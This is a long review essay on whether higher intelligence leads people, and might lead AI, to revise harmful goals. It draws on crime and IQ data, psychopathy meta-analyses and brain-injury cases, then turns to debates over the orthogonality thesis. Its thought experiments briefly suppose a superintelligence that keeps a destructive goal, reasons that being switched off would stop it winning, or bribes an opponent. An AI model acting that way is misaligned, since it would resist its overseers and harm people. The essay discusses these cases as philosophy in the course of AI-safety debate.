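Crime records avoid much of this problem because they include able people who never did anything notable. On average, offenders score lower on intelligence tests. In the largest study, Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström (2012) linked the test scores of 700,514 men, all those born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 for whom they had the data, to records of violent crime. Men who scored lower at enlistment were more likely to be convicted of violence. When the researchers compared full brothers, the link shrank by about half, from a coefficient of −.19 to −.10, so family background explains part of it, as it did for voting and giving in Elinder and Erixson's study of Swedish men.

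The criminologist Joseph Schwartz and colleagues (2015) found much the same among 21,513 Finns born in 1987. Across most of the range, people with higher intelligence committed less crime, though the pattern was less regular among the very highest and lowest scorers.

Older reviews put the average gap between offenders and others at roughly 8 to 10 IQ points. If the gap is 8 points and offenders' scores follow a normal curve around 92 with the usual spread, about 0.6% of offenders would have an IQ of 130 or more, compared with 2.3% of the general population. Very able offenders would then be about a quarter as common as they would be if offenders scored like everyone else. There would still be nearly 600 of them among every 100,000 offenders, more than enough for biographers to write about.

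Clever criminals might avoid getting caught. Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva (1988) tested this with young New Zealanders who admitted to offenses in confidence. Those known to the police were no less intelligent than those who had escaped notice, and both groups scored below people who reported little or no offending. James Oleson got a different result in *Criminal Genius* (2016), where 465 people with extremely high IQs reported somewhat more offending than a comparison group. But most of them belonged to a society for people with high IQs and had volunteered for a survey about crime, so they may not be typical of very intelligent people.

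Crime records cover theft and assault much better than harm that a state permits or orders. A register like Sweden's, kept in wartime Berlin, would have shown most of the men at Wannsee as law-abiding. Intelligent people may also commit less crime because they have better jobs, more to lose and a clearer idea of the consequences. Wiggam explained the honesty of his schoolchildren in a similar way. The records are evidence against the impression famous cases easily create, that brilliant people are especially dangerous, but they don't show whether anyone gave up a harmful goal after thinking about it.

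### "Always" and "usually"

One sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what always happens. Göring's IQ score of 138 refutes the claim that high intelligence always brings decent ends. A more careful claim is that intelligent people always drop harmful ends once they examine them. Refuting it requires an intelligent person who really examined the end itself and kept it. Heidegger, Kaczynski and some of the officers Wildt studied come close, but a determined defender of the claim could dispute each case, because Heidegger never faced the victims' point of view, Kaczynski may have been ill, and the officers believed absurd things about Jews.

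Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but together they could explain away almost any counterexample, because hardly anyone reflects with full information, perfect health and no blind spots. If every failure to improve counts as proof that the reflection was inadequate, the claim is true by definition and no biography could count against it. It also can't be used to predict what able people will do, since Sakharov didn't reflect under ideal conditions either.

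We can't tell from these cases what capable people with harmful goals usually do. To learn that, someone would have to start with a group of such people, find out which of them examine their goals, and count how many give them up. Of the cases here, the scientists who built the atomic bomb come closest to being such a group, but they disagreed about whether their goal was harmful at all.

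## Can intelligence survive the loss of moral concern?

Ohlendorf and Kaczynski both had moral views of a sort and could give reasons for what they did. But some people seem to have very little concern for right and wrong, either as a lasting part of their personality or because of a brain injury. If such people can still be intelligent, intelligence doesn't guarantee moral concern.

People who lack moral concern also matter to the question of how reflection changes values. Someone who examines one of her values judges it by other things she cares about. If she doesn't care about other people, it is hard to see how careful thought alone would make her start. But if people who lack moral concern usually turn out to be much less intelligent, intelligence and moral concern may depend on each other, and we might expect very intelligent people to be moral.

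### What psychopathy is

Psychopathy is a cluster of fairly stable personality traits that includes callousness, deceitfulness, grandiosity and impulsiveness. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) explain in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates psychopaths from everyone else. Psychopathy differs from antisocial personality disorder, which psychiatrists diagnose mainly from behavior. Only a small proportion of people with that diagnosis score high enough on psychopathy to count as psychopaths.

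The standard measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare designed for use with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads his records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a total of up to 40. Researchers often treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy. Most of the items belong to one of four facets:

- **Interpersonal:** superficial charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation.
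- **Affective:** callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse.
- **Lifestyle:** impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and lack of long-term goals.
- **Antisocial:** early behavior problems and a varied criminal record.

The first two facets make up Factor 1 and the other two make up Factor 2. Moral concern belongs mostly to the affective facet. A reckless man with many convictions can score fairly high overall while still feeling some remorse, so the total score is only a rough guide to how much someone cares about other people.

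### Are psychopathic people more or less intelligent?

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wrote the first detailed account of psychopathy in 1941. He thought psychopaths were "usually more clever than the average person", according to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*. Films about brilliant killers have kept this idea popular. It is also plausible that psychopaths are less clever than average, since people who can't get what they want by ability might resort to manipulation.

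O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested both ideas in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*. The "dark triad" consists of psychopathy, narcissism (a sense of superiority) and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others). Across 48 samples totaling 10,313 people, the average correlations between these traits and intelligence ranged from −.05 to .03, which supports neither idea. But the researchers left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so probably few participants were very psychopathic.

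Two later meta-analyses included prisoners. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined 105 correlations between psychopathy and intelligence, and *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 152, from 34,253 people. The last column of the table shows how many people in the more intelligent half would be above the median on each trait.

| Trait | Source | Correlation with intelligence | Above the median |
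|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, total | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | −.07 | 48% |
| Psychopathy, total | Michels | −.08 | 48% |
| Interpersonal facet | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | .14 | 54% |
| Affective facet | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | −.16 | 45% |
| Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial) | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | −.09 | 47% |
| Machiavellianism | Michels | .02 | 51% |
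| Narcissism | Michels | .02 | 51% |

At a correlation of −.07, a person one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would have an IQ about one point below average. For the affective facet, the difference is two to three points. Intelligent people are therefore slightly less likely to be callous, but many callous people have average or high intelligence.

The results for separate facets rest on fewer studies than the results for total scores. Michels found no link between intelligence and the interpersonal facet, so manipulative people may be no brighter than others. The negative link with the affective facet has some independent support. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* reports that the affective facet was the only one that correlated with intelligence in that group, again weakly.

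One of Michels's results doesn't fit this pattern. Michels pooled the original data from seven research teams, covering 966 people, and found a correlation of −.32, although the correlation within most of the seven samples was around −.1. The separate samples may have understated the link because people in the same prison or hospital tend to have similar scores, which weakens correlations. But pooling can also exaggerate a link. If people in one institution are both less intelligent and more psychopathic than those in another, the combined data will show a correlation even if none exists within either. Michels trusts the much larger meta-analysis more. Even at −.32, people who scored ten points higher on the 40-point checklist would have IQs only about five points lower on average.

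Cruelty may be linked to intelligence somewhat more strongly than the dark triad is. Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decision-making, found a correlation of −.24 between IQ and sadism in a sample of 701 people. But it also found −.20 for narcissism, which is far from the meta-analytic average, so its sample may have been unusual.

### Gifted students in Russia

If high ability went with a lack of moral concern, or protected against it, the difference should be easiest to see among exceptionally able people. *Ordinary extraordinary* (Likhanov, Tsigeman and colleagues, 2020) compared 973 Russian adolescents at a selective center for science and mathematics with 1,261 pupils from ordinary schools. In one month in 2019, the center admitted 400 of 22,000 applicants.

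Students at the center and in ordinary schools rated themselves about equally psychopathic. On a five-point scale, boys averaged 2.19 at the center and 2.21 in ordinary schools, and girls averaged 2.07 and 2.05. The selected students reported slightly less helpful and considerate behavior, by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale.

The center chose students for achievements such as winning academic competitions, not for their IQ. Years of intense competition might make teenagers less helpful or leave them less time to help others. The students may also have rated themselves against others at the center. Likhanov and colleagues suggest this to explain why such hard-working students described themselves as less conscientious. The study gives no sign that talented adolescents are unusually callous or unusually kind.

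### Telling moral rules from conventions

A person without moral concern may not understand morality, or may understand it and not care. Psychologists have tried to separate these possibilities with a task first used on children. The experimenter describes wrongful acts and asks whether each would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* notes that children as young as three think it would be fine to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, but still wrong to hit someone or pull their hair. They treat the rule against talking as a convention and the other two as moral rules.

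In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders in secure hospitals. The psychopathic men failed to make the distinction. They said that conventional offenses, like moral ones, would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. Blair had expected the reverse, that they would treat moral rules as conventions. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention harm to victims when they explained why an act was wrong.

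Blair took this as evidence that people who don't feel empathy fail to learn how harming someone differs from breaking other rules. But the men were in custody and would have wanted to seem reformed, which gave them an obvious reason to condemn everything.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed this incentive. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones, so the prisoners could not simply condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although scores on some facets of psychopathy did. Intelligence also predicted performance, so the task may partly measure general reasoning. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

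Other research also suggests that their understanding is mostly intact. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found only a small link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked students whether it would be acceptable to harm one person to save others, and separately whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

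Gawronski and Ng describe a study in which Americans judged moral dilemmas either by their own standards or by what they thought society would accept. If psychopathic people differed from others only in misreading society's standards, psychopathy should have made the same difference to both kinds of answer. The results suggest that they misread these standards to some extent but also hold different ones themselves.

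### A man who could reason but not decide

Brain injuries let researchers compare a person's life before and after the injury. The neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio (1985) described a patient they called EVR, a successful accountant with a wife and children. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumor pressing on his frontal lobes, along with much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

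EVR still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and his memory and language were normal. But he lost his savings after going into business with a man others had warned him about, couldn't keep a job, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared the seating, menu and atmosphere of each one without settling on any.

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) later tested whether EVR had lost his social and moral knowledge. He could think of several ways to handle an awkward situation and predict the consequences of each. On Kohlberg's moral dilemmas, he reasoned between the conventional and postconventional stages, which is higher than most adults reach. Damasio's explanation was that EVR had lost the emotional reactions that normally make some options feel better than others. Patients with similar injuries showed almost no bodily response to disturbing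 pictures, though they could describe what was in them.

EVR's case is good evidence that a person can reason well about what to do and still not act on that reasoning. It is weaker evidence about moral concern, because he was not cruel or violent and harmed himself more than anyone else. Later work suggests that this kind of injury can affect some moral judgments. Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) found that six patients with damage to the same region were unusually willing to endorse killing one person with their own hands to save several.

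### Injury before moral learning

EVR had 35 years to learn moral rules before his operation. Steven Anderson, Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1999) studied two young adults, a woman and a man, who had injured much the same part of the brain in infancy. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and the man had had a tumor removed at three months.

Both grew up in stable homes with well-educated parents, and their siblings developed normally. Both had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole and got into fights from an early age, and punishment made little difference. They showed no remorse, and they neglected their own children.

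Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about morality. Their answers to Kohlberg's dilemmas were at the preconventional level, where people think mainly about avoiding punishment. This suggests that children need this part of the brain to acquire moral knowledge, but adults who lose the use of it can keep what they have already learned. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later found that a larger group of patients with early injuries were more likely than others to approve of selfish acts that break moral rules.

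These two patients come closer than EVR to showing that intelligence can develop without moral concern. They learned to speak, read and solve problems well enough to get normal test scores, but their moral learning largely failed. We can't tell from two cases how often this happens, and neither patient was exceptionally intelligent. They also learned poorly from their own experience. In a card game, they kept choosing decks that paid well at first but cost them more in the long run.

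### Railton's argument for a shared root

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks moral and general learning are hard to separate. His paper *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) examines how AI systems might become sensitive to ethical concerns, starting from how children do. Infants learn by predicting what will happen next, and most importantly what other people will do. To do this well, they have to work out what others want and believe, and picture a situation from someone else's viewpoint, which ethics also requires.

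Infants also have to trust other people before they have proof that they are reliable, or they would never learn from them. They soon start cooperating in return. Toddlers try to help a stranger struggling with a task, without any reward, and by three or four, children object to rules they consider harmful or unfair. Railton concludes that there may be a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations. If so, it would be difficult to remove someone's moral sensitivity without impairing their intelligence, and high general intelligence would tend to bring moral responsiveness with it.

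He offers psychopathy as suggestive evidence. He says psychopathic people have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others. He also cites two studies that link psychopathy to lower general ability, one on adolescents in a psychiatric hospital.

The meta-analyses support this only weakly. In research with the CNI model, psychopathy correlated at −.45 with sensitivity to moral norms, but its correlation with intelligence is only about −.07. If the two capacities depended on the same thing, a trait that weakens the first so much should lower the second by more than this. Much of the small link with intelligence also comes from Factor 2, which covers impulsiveness and crime. Impulsive people may do worse on tests, and less intelligent people are more likely to have criminal records, without either fact having much to do with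 moral concern.

The affective facet, at −.16, is better evidence for Railton because it measures callousness more directly, but a difference of two or three IQ points is far from a serious impairment. He might reply that serious impairment appears only when moral concern is almost completely absent. Michels's pooled data allow a rough check because they include many people with high psychopathy scores. They show little sign of such a threshold, since a straight line explained 10.4% of the variation in IQ and curves that could have captured a sudden drop at high scores explained about 11%.

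Railton's better reply is that IQ is too narrow a measure. By intelligence he means the ability to solve open-ended problems, and EVR lost much of this ability while his test scores stayed high. The two patients with early injuries could not plan their lives either. All three had poor judgment about other people or moral rules, and also about their own interests. This fits the idea of a shared root, but the injuries may instead have damaged two separate abilities that depend on neighboring tissue.

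Machiavellian people are harder to explain with this argument. They care little about others but can plan, and their intelligence is about average. Railton accepts that they may be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting those around them. But he argues that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from building one, and that no known society consists mainly of people who behave this way.

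That may well be true, but it changes the claim from one about individuals to one about groups. A group may need widespread honesty and cooperation to learn as much as it can, while one member can benefit from what the others learn without caring about them. Dung adds that even someone who understood morality perfectly might not want to act on it. Railton's own example of language allows for such people. He argues that a shared language lasts only because enough speakers use it sincerely, but a habitual liar can learn it as well as anyone else.

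## Does the human evidence count against the claim that any intelligence can have any goal?

Railton's argument is about how minds learn. Müller and Cannon start from the more familiar observation that people sometimes look at what they want and decide to want something else. They think this undermines the usual argument that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity while pursuing a foolish goal.

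### Müller and Cannon's argument

Müller and Cannon reason roughly as follows.

1. The usual argument has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
2. The first premise is about general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so it has our kind of intelligence and more of it.
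3. People have general intelligence, and they reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act accordingly.
4. A mind with far more general intelligence should be able to do the same.
5. The orthogonality thesis is therefore plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to given goals.
6. Since each premise is true only of a different kind of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

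Defenders of the usual argument could say that instrumental intelligence is enough to make a machine dangerous. Müller and Cannon respond with the example of a program that plays Go. An ordinary Go program has no information about anything outside the game, so it is no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason about things outside the game couldn't also consider that some of them matter more than winning.

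In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that a machine whose goal is to win at Go could consider whether sparing people is better, but that intelligence also involves rejecting what is false. If "better" means better by the standard of the machine's own goal, nothing is better than winning at Go, and the machine would be right to think so. If "better" instead means causing less suffering, the machine could agree that sparing people is better and still not care.

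Müller and Cannon seem to take the thesis to claim more than its defenders do. In a forum discussion of their paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, they said that under their interpretation an agent can't consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than one full of pain. A reader replied that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. The reader's interpretation is closer to what Bostrom wrote.

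### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a generally intelligent agent might fail to give up a bad goal. They reject all four, arguing that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. The table compares what people do with what Häggström expects of a superintelligence.

| Way of failing | People | Häggström on a superintelligence |
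|---|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | Most people can, to some extent | Impossible, because a superintelligence can do whatever people can |
| It can reflect but doesn't | Common, since people seldom question their values | Uncertain, and may depend on its design |
| It reflects but never revises | Some people revise, but many find reasons to keep what they have | The usual outcome, with a few exceptions |
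| It revises but doesn't act | Many ethicists who condemn eating meat still eat it | Impossible, because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts towards |

People sometimes revise their goals, which shows that general intelligence doesn't prevent it. But Müller and Cannon have to show that a superintelligence wouldn't keep a bad goal, because it would be dangerous if it even might. Human experience doesn't support that stronger claim, since people often fail in the last three of these ways.

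### Judging one goal by another

Häggström thinks a machine that reflected on its final goal would nearly always keep it. Suppose its only goal is to make paperclips, and something prompts it to consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would produce fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

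This mechanism protects good and bad values equally. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die.

There are exceptions in which an agent has reason to change its goals. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a machine whose goal is to make paperclips adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. It also promises a mountain of paperclips in return. The paperclip maker agrees because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, or because it already has the final goal of becoming compassionate.

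Bostrom's last case most resembles ordinary human reflection. A woman who wishes she were kinder has a reason to work on her own desires, and intelligence may help her do it. But she has to have the wish first, which is close to what Stanovich's theory predicts.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that paperclips aren't worth much and choose something better. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would have had a goal like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than simply making paperclips. He admits that this is a bit circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute. His reply also rules out counterexamples in advance, since any goal that a mind gives up on reflection would not count as its final goal.

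*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and doesn't take the necessary means to it, but an agent that abandons the goal no longer has it, so it isn't irrational in this way. A defender of Häggström could answer that the machine decides while it still wants paperclips, and can foresee that changing its goal will mean fewer of them. In any case, the argument gives the machine no reason to choose a better goal, so it makes goals look less stable but no more likely to improve.

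If reflection nearly always protects final goals, why do people seem to change theirs? Häggström's explanation is that we don't know what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out different aims until one suits us. A reader in the forum discussion made a related objection to Müller and Cannon, who had written that a person brought up to want only paperclips could reflect and stop wanting them. The reader pointed out that she may have made paperclips to please her parents, and may stop once she no longer depends on them, which wouldn't require a change in her final goal. Müller and Cannon conceded that they have no theory of how goals relate to each other, and left open whether a person must keep some goal fixed to judge anything at all.

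The evidence about people doesn't settle whether any intelligence can have any goal. Rotblat's values seem to have stayed the same when he left the bomb project, and even Sakharov may have cared about strangers all along. Almost no study measures final goals, the things people want for their own sake. The third step of Müller and Cannon's argument is therefore less well supported than it seems, because it requires people to revise those goals. But nobody has shown that people's final goals stay fixed, either.

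### If there are moral truths

Häggström sees one way a machine might stop judging everything by paperclips. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to make the agent act on them. He calls this combination a tall order but doesn't rule it out.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, is more hopeful and gives the thesis only about a 50% chance of being true. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a fully rational person would notice that this is a mistake, and that an extremely intelligent machine would likewise notice that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't.

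Clever psychopaths are an obvious objection. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even they care about their own suffering, and that people often fail to do what they know they should, whereas a fully rational machine would not fail in this way. Almost everyone probably does mind their own pain. But that includes people of low intelligence, and animals mind pain too, so intelligence is unlikely to be the reason psychopaths do.

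The post opens with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that anyone who accepts the thesis as a practical guide has to stop believing that education can improve people morally. This doesn't follow if education works by appealing to concerns people already have. The students who bought less meat after a class on the subject probably already thought that causing needless suffering was wrong. A mind without that belief could understand everything in the class and still buy as much meat as before.

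Dung argues that even a very close connection between moral judgment and motivation wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards this view. But internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgment, so it doesn't rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. An internalist would conclude that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

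### Are people's final goals just basic drives?

Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals, but thinks it might have no motive to change them. Dung gives two replies to the objection that people do seem to find such a motive. One is that AI systems may acquire their goals differently from people. Whether they do depends on how machines learn. The other is that we might regard people's final goals as basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. People don't stop wanting to breathe because they have thought about it, so on this view they would keep their final goals, as the paperclip machine does.

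A person who fasts still gets hungry, and a monk who keeps a vow of celibacy may feel sexual desire all his life. Both override a drive without revising it, so Dung could be right that the drives stay the same. But something outweighs them, and it isn't obviously another drive. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in a campaign to be treated as political prisoners. In 1941 Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish friar imprisoned at Auschwitz, volunteered to die in place of a stranger. If people's only final goals were food, oxygen, sex and survival, such acts would be hard to explain.

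*Will AI be able to rethink its goals?*, a forum post, uses suicide as evidence that intelligent beings can override their biological goals. It anticipates the reply that people who kill themselves are pursuing another biological goal, escape from suffering. Similar replies are possible in the other cases, since Kolbe may have hoped for heaven and the prisoners may have wanted their comrades' respect.

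Such replies are fair only if we list the drives in advance. We can then test the suggestion, and Kolbe counts against it. If we may add a new drive whenever someone acts against the old ones, no human case could ever count against it. Treating only drives as final goals also leaves out most of what people mean by values. Kolbe and the guards at Auschwitz all needed to eat, so knowing that a person's drives never change tells us very little about how he will treat others. Hunger is also a poor model for the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, because a meal satisfies hunger for a while, but no number of paperclips would ever be enough.

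The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on this suggestion, but other evidence could count against the thesis. Dung thinks that undermining it would require showing that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Similarly, Yudkowsky says the thesis would be contradicted if agents had special difficulty holding on to any goal other than being nice. The number of clever people who become vegetarians doesn't bear on this, but research on people with brain injuries does, because it can show which abilities people lose along with moral concern.

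### Guarantee, tendency and permission

Someone who thinks that intelligence leads people to rethink their goals could mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Claim | Human evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Guarantee: any sufficiently intelligent agent will revise a bad goal | A single able person who examined a bad goal and kept it would refute it |
| Tendency: greater intelligence makes revision more likely | How often people at different levels of ability revise their goals |
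| Permission: intelligence makes revision possible | A single person who reflected on a final goal and changed it would establish it |

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, summarizes the orthogonality thesis as the idea that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goals. Only the claim that intelligence does guarantee such goals contradicts the thesis. Müller and Cannon's appeal to human experience supports the weaker claim that intelligence allows agents to rethink their goals, but their conclusion needs something close to a guarantee.

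In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Armstrong cites famous scientists as a hint that intelligence has little effect on ethics. He mentions Darwin, who was humane, Newton, who was vindictive, and Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize winner who became a committed Nazi. Dung reports that Aaronson has used the same kind of evidence to argue the opposite, pointing out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. Many of them were Jewish, however, and had to leave regardless of their moral insight. Both men rely on famous cases, which is a bigger problem for Aaronson because he needs to show a tendency, while Armstrong needs only one good example.

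People often confuse these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a poll that asked forum readers what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The samples are tiny, but if many people do take the thesis to mean that there is no relationship, they will think a strong correlation in humans refutes it.

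Even a strong correlation between intelligence and values would not count against the claim that any intelligence can have any goal. Suppose intelligence correlated at .60 with concern for everyone's welfare, several times more strongly than in most studies of values. About 70% of the more intelligent half would then be above the median in that concern. In a group of 1,000 people, nearly 150 of the more intelligent 500 would still be below it, and each of them would show that someone can be more intelligent than most people and care less than most about everyone's welfare.

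Even a perfect correlation between intelligence and kindness in humans might not hold for other minds. Bostrom describes all human minds as a small, tight cluster among the minds that could exist. He counts even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the bawdy comedian Benny Hill as close neighbors, with nearly identical brains. All humans might share something that links intelligence to kindness, such as a long childhood in other people's care, and a mind outside the cluster might lack it. Similarly, someone who had studied only monkeys and dolphins might conclude that clever animals live in groups, but octopuses are clever and mostly live alone.

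Armstrong shows that to deny the thesis, a person has to believe there is some goal that no capable agent could have. A whole society determined to build such an agent would have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources. A correlation among people, however strong, is not evidence for anything like that.

If every intelligent creature anyone had ever met grew kinder as it learned, we would still have some reason to expect the same of a new mind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that the shared origin of all known intelligence could weaken or strengthen this expectation. A mind with another origin might turn out quite differently, or intelligence might only be able to arise from a history like ours.

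### Positions in between

Some critics accept that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible but think that some are far more likely than others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that the two are separate in people. But an organism needs only some values to guide its learning, and they don't have to be kind, as with a wolf that learns what helps it catch deer.

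*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* applies similar reasoning to future machines. Where agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favor greater intelligence and more options should do better than the rest. If so, goals would tend to shift towards the pursuit of intelligence itself, not towards human morality.

Another intermediate view is the "obliqueness" thesis that greater intelligence changes what agents value but doesn't lead them all to the same goals. It lies between the orthogonal view, that becoming more intelligent leaves an agent's goals unchanged, and the "diagonal" view, that it eventually gives all agents the same goals.

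One reason to believe this is that people express their values in terms of what they think exists, and learning can change those beliefs. A nobleman who cares about keeping his family's blood pure might learn that blood doesn't carry heredity, and that he shares nearly all his genes with his servants. He then can't go on valuing exactly what he valued before. He might start to care about the few genes that differ, or about the family name, or he might decide that the whole idea was silly. What he ends up valuing depends on what else he cares about.

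Obliqueness fits the human evidence fairly well. Brighter students changed more at college, and different people can draw different conclusions from a conflict between a principle and a case. But almost any moderate finding would fit it, because its defenders don't say how much values should change or in which direction. Obliqueness is compatible with Bostrom's thesis if some very intelligent agents could still end up with terrible goals. It conflicts with Yudkowsky's strong form, in which an intelligent agent can pursue any achievable goal without extra complications.

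### An illustrative calculation

Human evidence can still make it more or less plausible that intelligence itself drives minds to revise their goals. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

One hypothesis is that intelligence leads any mind to revise its values. Another is that revision depends on particular motives that a mind may lack, such as sympathy or a wish to have good reasons. We can start by assigning each a 50% probability.

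Now consider a finding like the one from Minnesota, where more intelligent people changed their attitudes more, but only if they went to college. Call this a weak and conditional link. If intelligence drove revision in any mind, we would expect to see the link among people who skipped college too, so say the chance of this finding is only 0.1. It shouldn't be zero, because poor measurement can make a strong link look weak. If revision depends on particular motives, a weak and conditional link is less surprising, so say 0.3. Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of the first hypothesis:

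(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%

The first hypothesis has fallen from 50% to 25%, and the second has risen to 75%. The size of the change depends on the ratio between 0.1 and 0.3 and on the starting probabilities. With 0.2 and 0.3, the first hypothesis would fall only to 40%. With the original 0.1 and 0.3, someone who began 80% sure of the first hypothesis would still give it 57%.

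A strong link between intelligence and value revision at every level of education would have favored the first hypothesis, but perhaps not by much. Such a link might have a 60% chance of appearing if intelligence drives revision in any mind. It could easily have a 30% chance if revision depends on certain motives, because nearly everyone might have them. Finding the link would then raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to only 67%.

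Someone who favors the first hypothesis might object that people differ too little in intelligence for the effect to show, and that it appears only far above the human level. In that case a weak link in humans is about equally likely on both hypotheses, and the probabilities stay at 50%. But if people's failures to revise bad goals don't count against the hypothesis because people aren't intelligent enough, then their successes don't count for it either, and Müller and Cannon's argument relies on those successes.

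## Are artificial minds enough like people for the evidence to carry over?

Müller and Cannon assume that a superintelligent machine would have the same general intelligence as people, only more of it. Even if they are right, the machine might not rethink its goals as people do. People have feelings, parents, teachers and rivals as well as intelligence, and any of these could be what leads them to revise a value. If so, a machine would need something that has the same effect in order to revise its own.

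### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Most people seem to expect greater intelligence to make a machine more moral anyway. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with about 3,900 participants in total, and in all nine, participants expected greater intelligence to go with greater morality. The last was the study in which 365 British adults imagined a sudden gain in intelligence. The four pilot studies were about AI only, while in the other five, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some studies described the agent as very high or very low in intelligence, and others had participants rate it before and after a breakthrough made it far more intelligent.

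A more intelligent machine might well know more about what people consider wrong, so Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help. In one study of 362 people, the breakthrough raised competence ratings by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. Motivation ratings rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. Participants therefore expected intelligence to increase a machine's concern for others more than a man's, although there is better reason to expect such a link in humans, who live by cooperation. In the last study, Myers and Everett asked directly how much the breakthrough would change the agent and found no difference between Tom and OmegaAI.

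Participants generally trusted a more intelligent AI more, but they didn't consistently think it safer. Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four of the studies and less dangerous in two, and made no clear difference in the rest. These results are all based on British people's ratings of imaginary agents. It's also unclear why participants associated intelligence with trustworthiness. They may have applied a belief about humans to machines, or assumed that developers would make sure a clever machine behaved well.

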